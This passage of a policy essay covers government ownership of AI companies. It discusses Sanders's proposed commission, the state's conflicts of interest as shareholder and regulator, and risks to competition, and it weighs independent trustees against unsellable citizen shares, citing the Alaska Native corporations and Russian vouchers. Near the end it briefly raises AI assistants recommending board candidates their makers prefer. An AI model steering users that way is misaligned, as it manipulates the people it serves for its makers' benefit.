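Sanders's commission would have more safeguards, including fixed terms and a ban on owning AI shares. But if one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress, its leaders would draw up every list of candidates and choose all seven commissioners, even though only four could belong to that party. Courts also might not enforce the limits on dismissing commissioners. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several agencies who had similar protection while their lawsuits continued.

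Cameron asks why a government that wants to regulate AI should buy shares instead of passing laws. The Commerce Department withdrew Anthropic's two best models in June without owning any part of the company. Unlike regulation, shares would give the government directors who can learn of a decision before the company carries it out, but those directors could use this knowledge to help the government rather than the public.

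### Regulating companies that the state owns

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of the company's models. DeHaven objects more broadly that the same government buys from these companies, investigates them and can prosecute them.

How much this matters depends on the size of the stake. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it gains 21 cents when an AI company earns another dollar of taxable profit. If it owned 5% of the shares, its gain would rise to about 25 cents. If it owned half, it would gain about 60 cents, more than all private shareholders combined. A small stake would therefore change the government's incentives much less than Sanders's plan would. However, a company that is losing money pays no tax,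 while its shares can still make the government richer.

Senator Elizabeth Warren fears that the government would also feel obliged to rescue companies it partly owned, according to Quartz. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for such rescues, but Congress could use other money.

Common ownership could also weaken competition. American Action Forum argues that representatives with the same instructions would sit on the boards of rival companies and vote in similar ways. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating competitors' behaviour, but a court might find it hard to tell coordination from several directors pursuing the same legal goals.

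### Independent trustees and shares for every citizen

Independent trustees are one way to separate a fund from the government. Judging by Norway's rules, this can work when a fund owns only small stakes in foreign companies. It would be harder if the fund owned half of the AI industry, because every politician would have a reason to influence the trustees. Voters could elect the trustees, as voters in the US state of Georgia elect the commission that regulates their power companies. That would at least prevent a president from appointing them all, though AI owners could spend money on those elections too.

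Another possibility is to give each citizen voting shares, but many people might sell them. In 1992 Russia's government began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and a few rich investors ended up controlling much of the country's industry.

Giving people shares they cannot sell prevents ownership from passing to a few buyers. In 1971 the US Congress settled land claims in Alaska partly by creating companies for about 80,000 Alaska Natives, most of whom received 100 shares in a regional company. They vote for its directors and receive dividends, but may not sell the shares unless the shareholders vote to allow it. This restriction has helped keep the companies owned by the original shareholders and their heirs for more than fifty years.

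AI companies with hundreds of millions of shareholders would be harder to control. A single vote would almost never change the result, so most people would have little reason to study the candidates for the board. They could let a union, a charity or a political party vote on their behalf, and move their votes if it served them badly. Several competing organisations would then hold the power that seven commissioners would have under Sanders's bill. People would still have to watch for agreements between these organisations, and for AI assistants that recommended the candidates their makers preferred.

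Individual shares would also be harder to take away than a dividend. Alaska's governor could halve the payment with a veto, but a government cancelling everyone's shares would have to openly take property from every household. Owners could sue, and they would find it easier to organise because they would know at once that everyone else had suffered the same loss. This protection would depend on the government obeying the courts, or on soldiers and police refusing to act against so many people.
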